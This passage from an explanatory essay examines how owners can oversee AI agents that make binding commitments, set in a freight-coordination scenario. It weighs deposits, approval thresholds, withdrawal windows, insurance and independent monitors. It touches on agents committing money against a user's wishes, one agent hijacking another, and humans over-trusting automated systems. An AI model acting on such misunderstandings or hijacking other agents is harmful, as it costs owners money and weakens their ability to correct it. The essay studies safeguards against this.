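| Insurance | An insurer will compensate them | Veto at any time | The insurer, with the owner paying premiums and perhaps part of the claim |
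| Limits on permitted commitments | This adds no assurance by itself | Keep control where the rules require it | Depends on the other arrangements |

Chan and colleagues note that an agent that misunderstands its user could commit money to a project the user doesn't support. Capping the deposit limits that loss, and the owner can still stop the agent by forfeiting the money. A deposit of 13 from the principal can discourage a change of mind, but it is far less than the 108 needed to compensate the other nine companies for a veto.

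The owner can let the agent make small promises alone and require a person to approve any promise above a set value. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer" that could do this by detecting actions that need attention and letting someone intervene. A record of the approval would also help show who was responsible. The limit should apply to the total as well as to each promise. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of 1,000 could make fifty promises of 900 each and commit its owner to 45,000 without anyone's approval.

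Approval also depends on people paying attention. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted its judgement. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue, without a new experiment, that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, so a company may get better oversight by asking for approval rarely.

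The freight companies could let any owner withdraw until Friday, and a single withdrawal would cancel Sunday's move for everyone. If an owner withdraws before the deadline, the other companies each get 12 instead of 0. If each owner withdraws 2% of the time and nobody backs out after Friday, a company that stays in can expect 18.7 in the group of ten. In the group of a hundred it can expect 13.1, which is still better than 12, although the move goes ahead only about 13% of the time.

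A waiting period could also make commitment races less dangerous, because companies with clashing demands would have time to notice the conflict and withdraw without penalty. Each might still wait for the other to give way. One way to break the deadlock is to let only the company that committed second make its decision depend on the first company's, so that it could choose to withdraw unless the first company does. This requires a trusted clock to establish who committed first, and it fails if companies can make immediately binding commitments elsewhere. The waiting period also doesn't help if someone discovers a fault after it ends.

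An insurer could pay the 12 owed to each disappointed company. With a 2% veto rate, the break-even premium would be about 2 per company in the group of ten and about 10 in the group of a hundred, which is more than the 8 each company gains from a successful move. Insurance spreads the cost of vetoes but doesn't remove it, so it would help the larger group only if it also made vetoes rarer.

Full insurance cover could make vetoes more common, because owners would have less reason to avoid them. Chan and colleagues warn that users might similarly supervise their agents less carefully if the agents' actions were easy to reverse. They suggest premiums, deductibles or co-payments to counter this, and an insurer covering vetoes could likewise make the owner pay the first part of each claim.

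Another proposal is to give a third party the power to reverse a deal. Two users could let their agents make a deal on the condition that an independent monitor can undo it if one agent has hijacked the other. Neither owner could then cancel just because the price had changed, but the monitor could still correct a serious fault. This would work well for payments, but it can't undo physical harm.

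Hammond and colleagues suggest specifying where AI agents may make commitments and of what kind. They point to existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. The line would be harder to draw in business. "I will move only if everyone else does" and "I will move only if everyone pays me 7" are both conditional commitments. A ban on demanding payment would prevent the second, but it would also prevent a company with old software from asking for fair compensation for joining. Requiring a person to approve any irrevocable demand for payment would be less restrictive, but that person could still approve extortion.

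### Evidence that could decide between them

The best arrangement depends largely on why and when owners overrule their agents. If owners mostly veto because they change their minds, a modest deposit should prevent many vetoes. If they usually discover problems before the promised date, a free withdrawal period would be cheaper. If the serious problems appear later, someone must still be able to stop the agent, and insurance or a guarantee from a wealthy company would have to cover the losses. Companies could find out by recording when and why each veto happens. The records would also show whether owners tend to veto together, which matters a lot in large groups.

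Approval rules need a different test. Researchers could mix commitments containing deliberate errors in with real ones and measure what share of the errors reviewers catch in the first week and after several months. If reviewers caught a smaller share later, that would support Mitchell and colleagues' argument and count against relying on approval alone.

Tewolde and colleagues tested the same language models in the same games under several remedies, and the arrangements could be compared in the same way. But their games had no owners who could overrule the agents. A follow-up could give each agent an owner who sometimes has a good reason to veto, then run the freight game with ten and with a hundred companies. It should measure the losses from mistaken commitments as well as how often the groups succeed, because an arrangement that nobody can interrupt might succeed very often and still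 cause severe losses when a commitment is mistaken.
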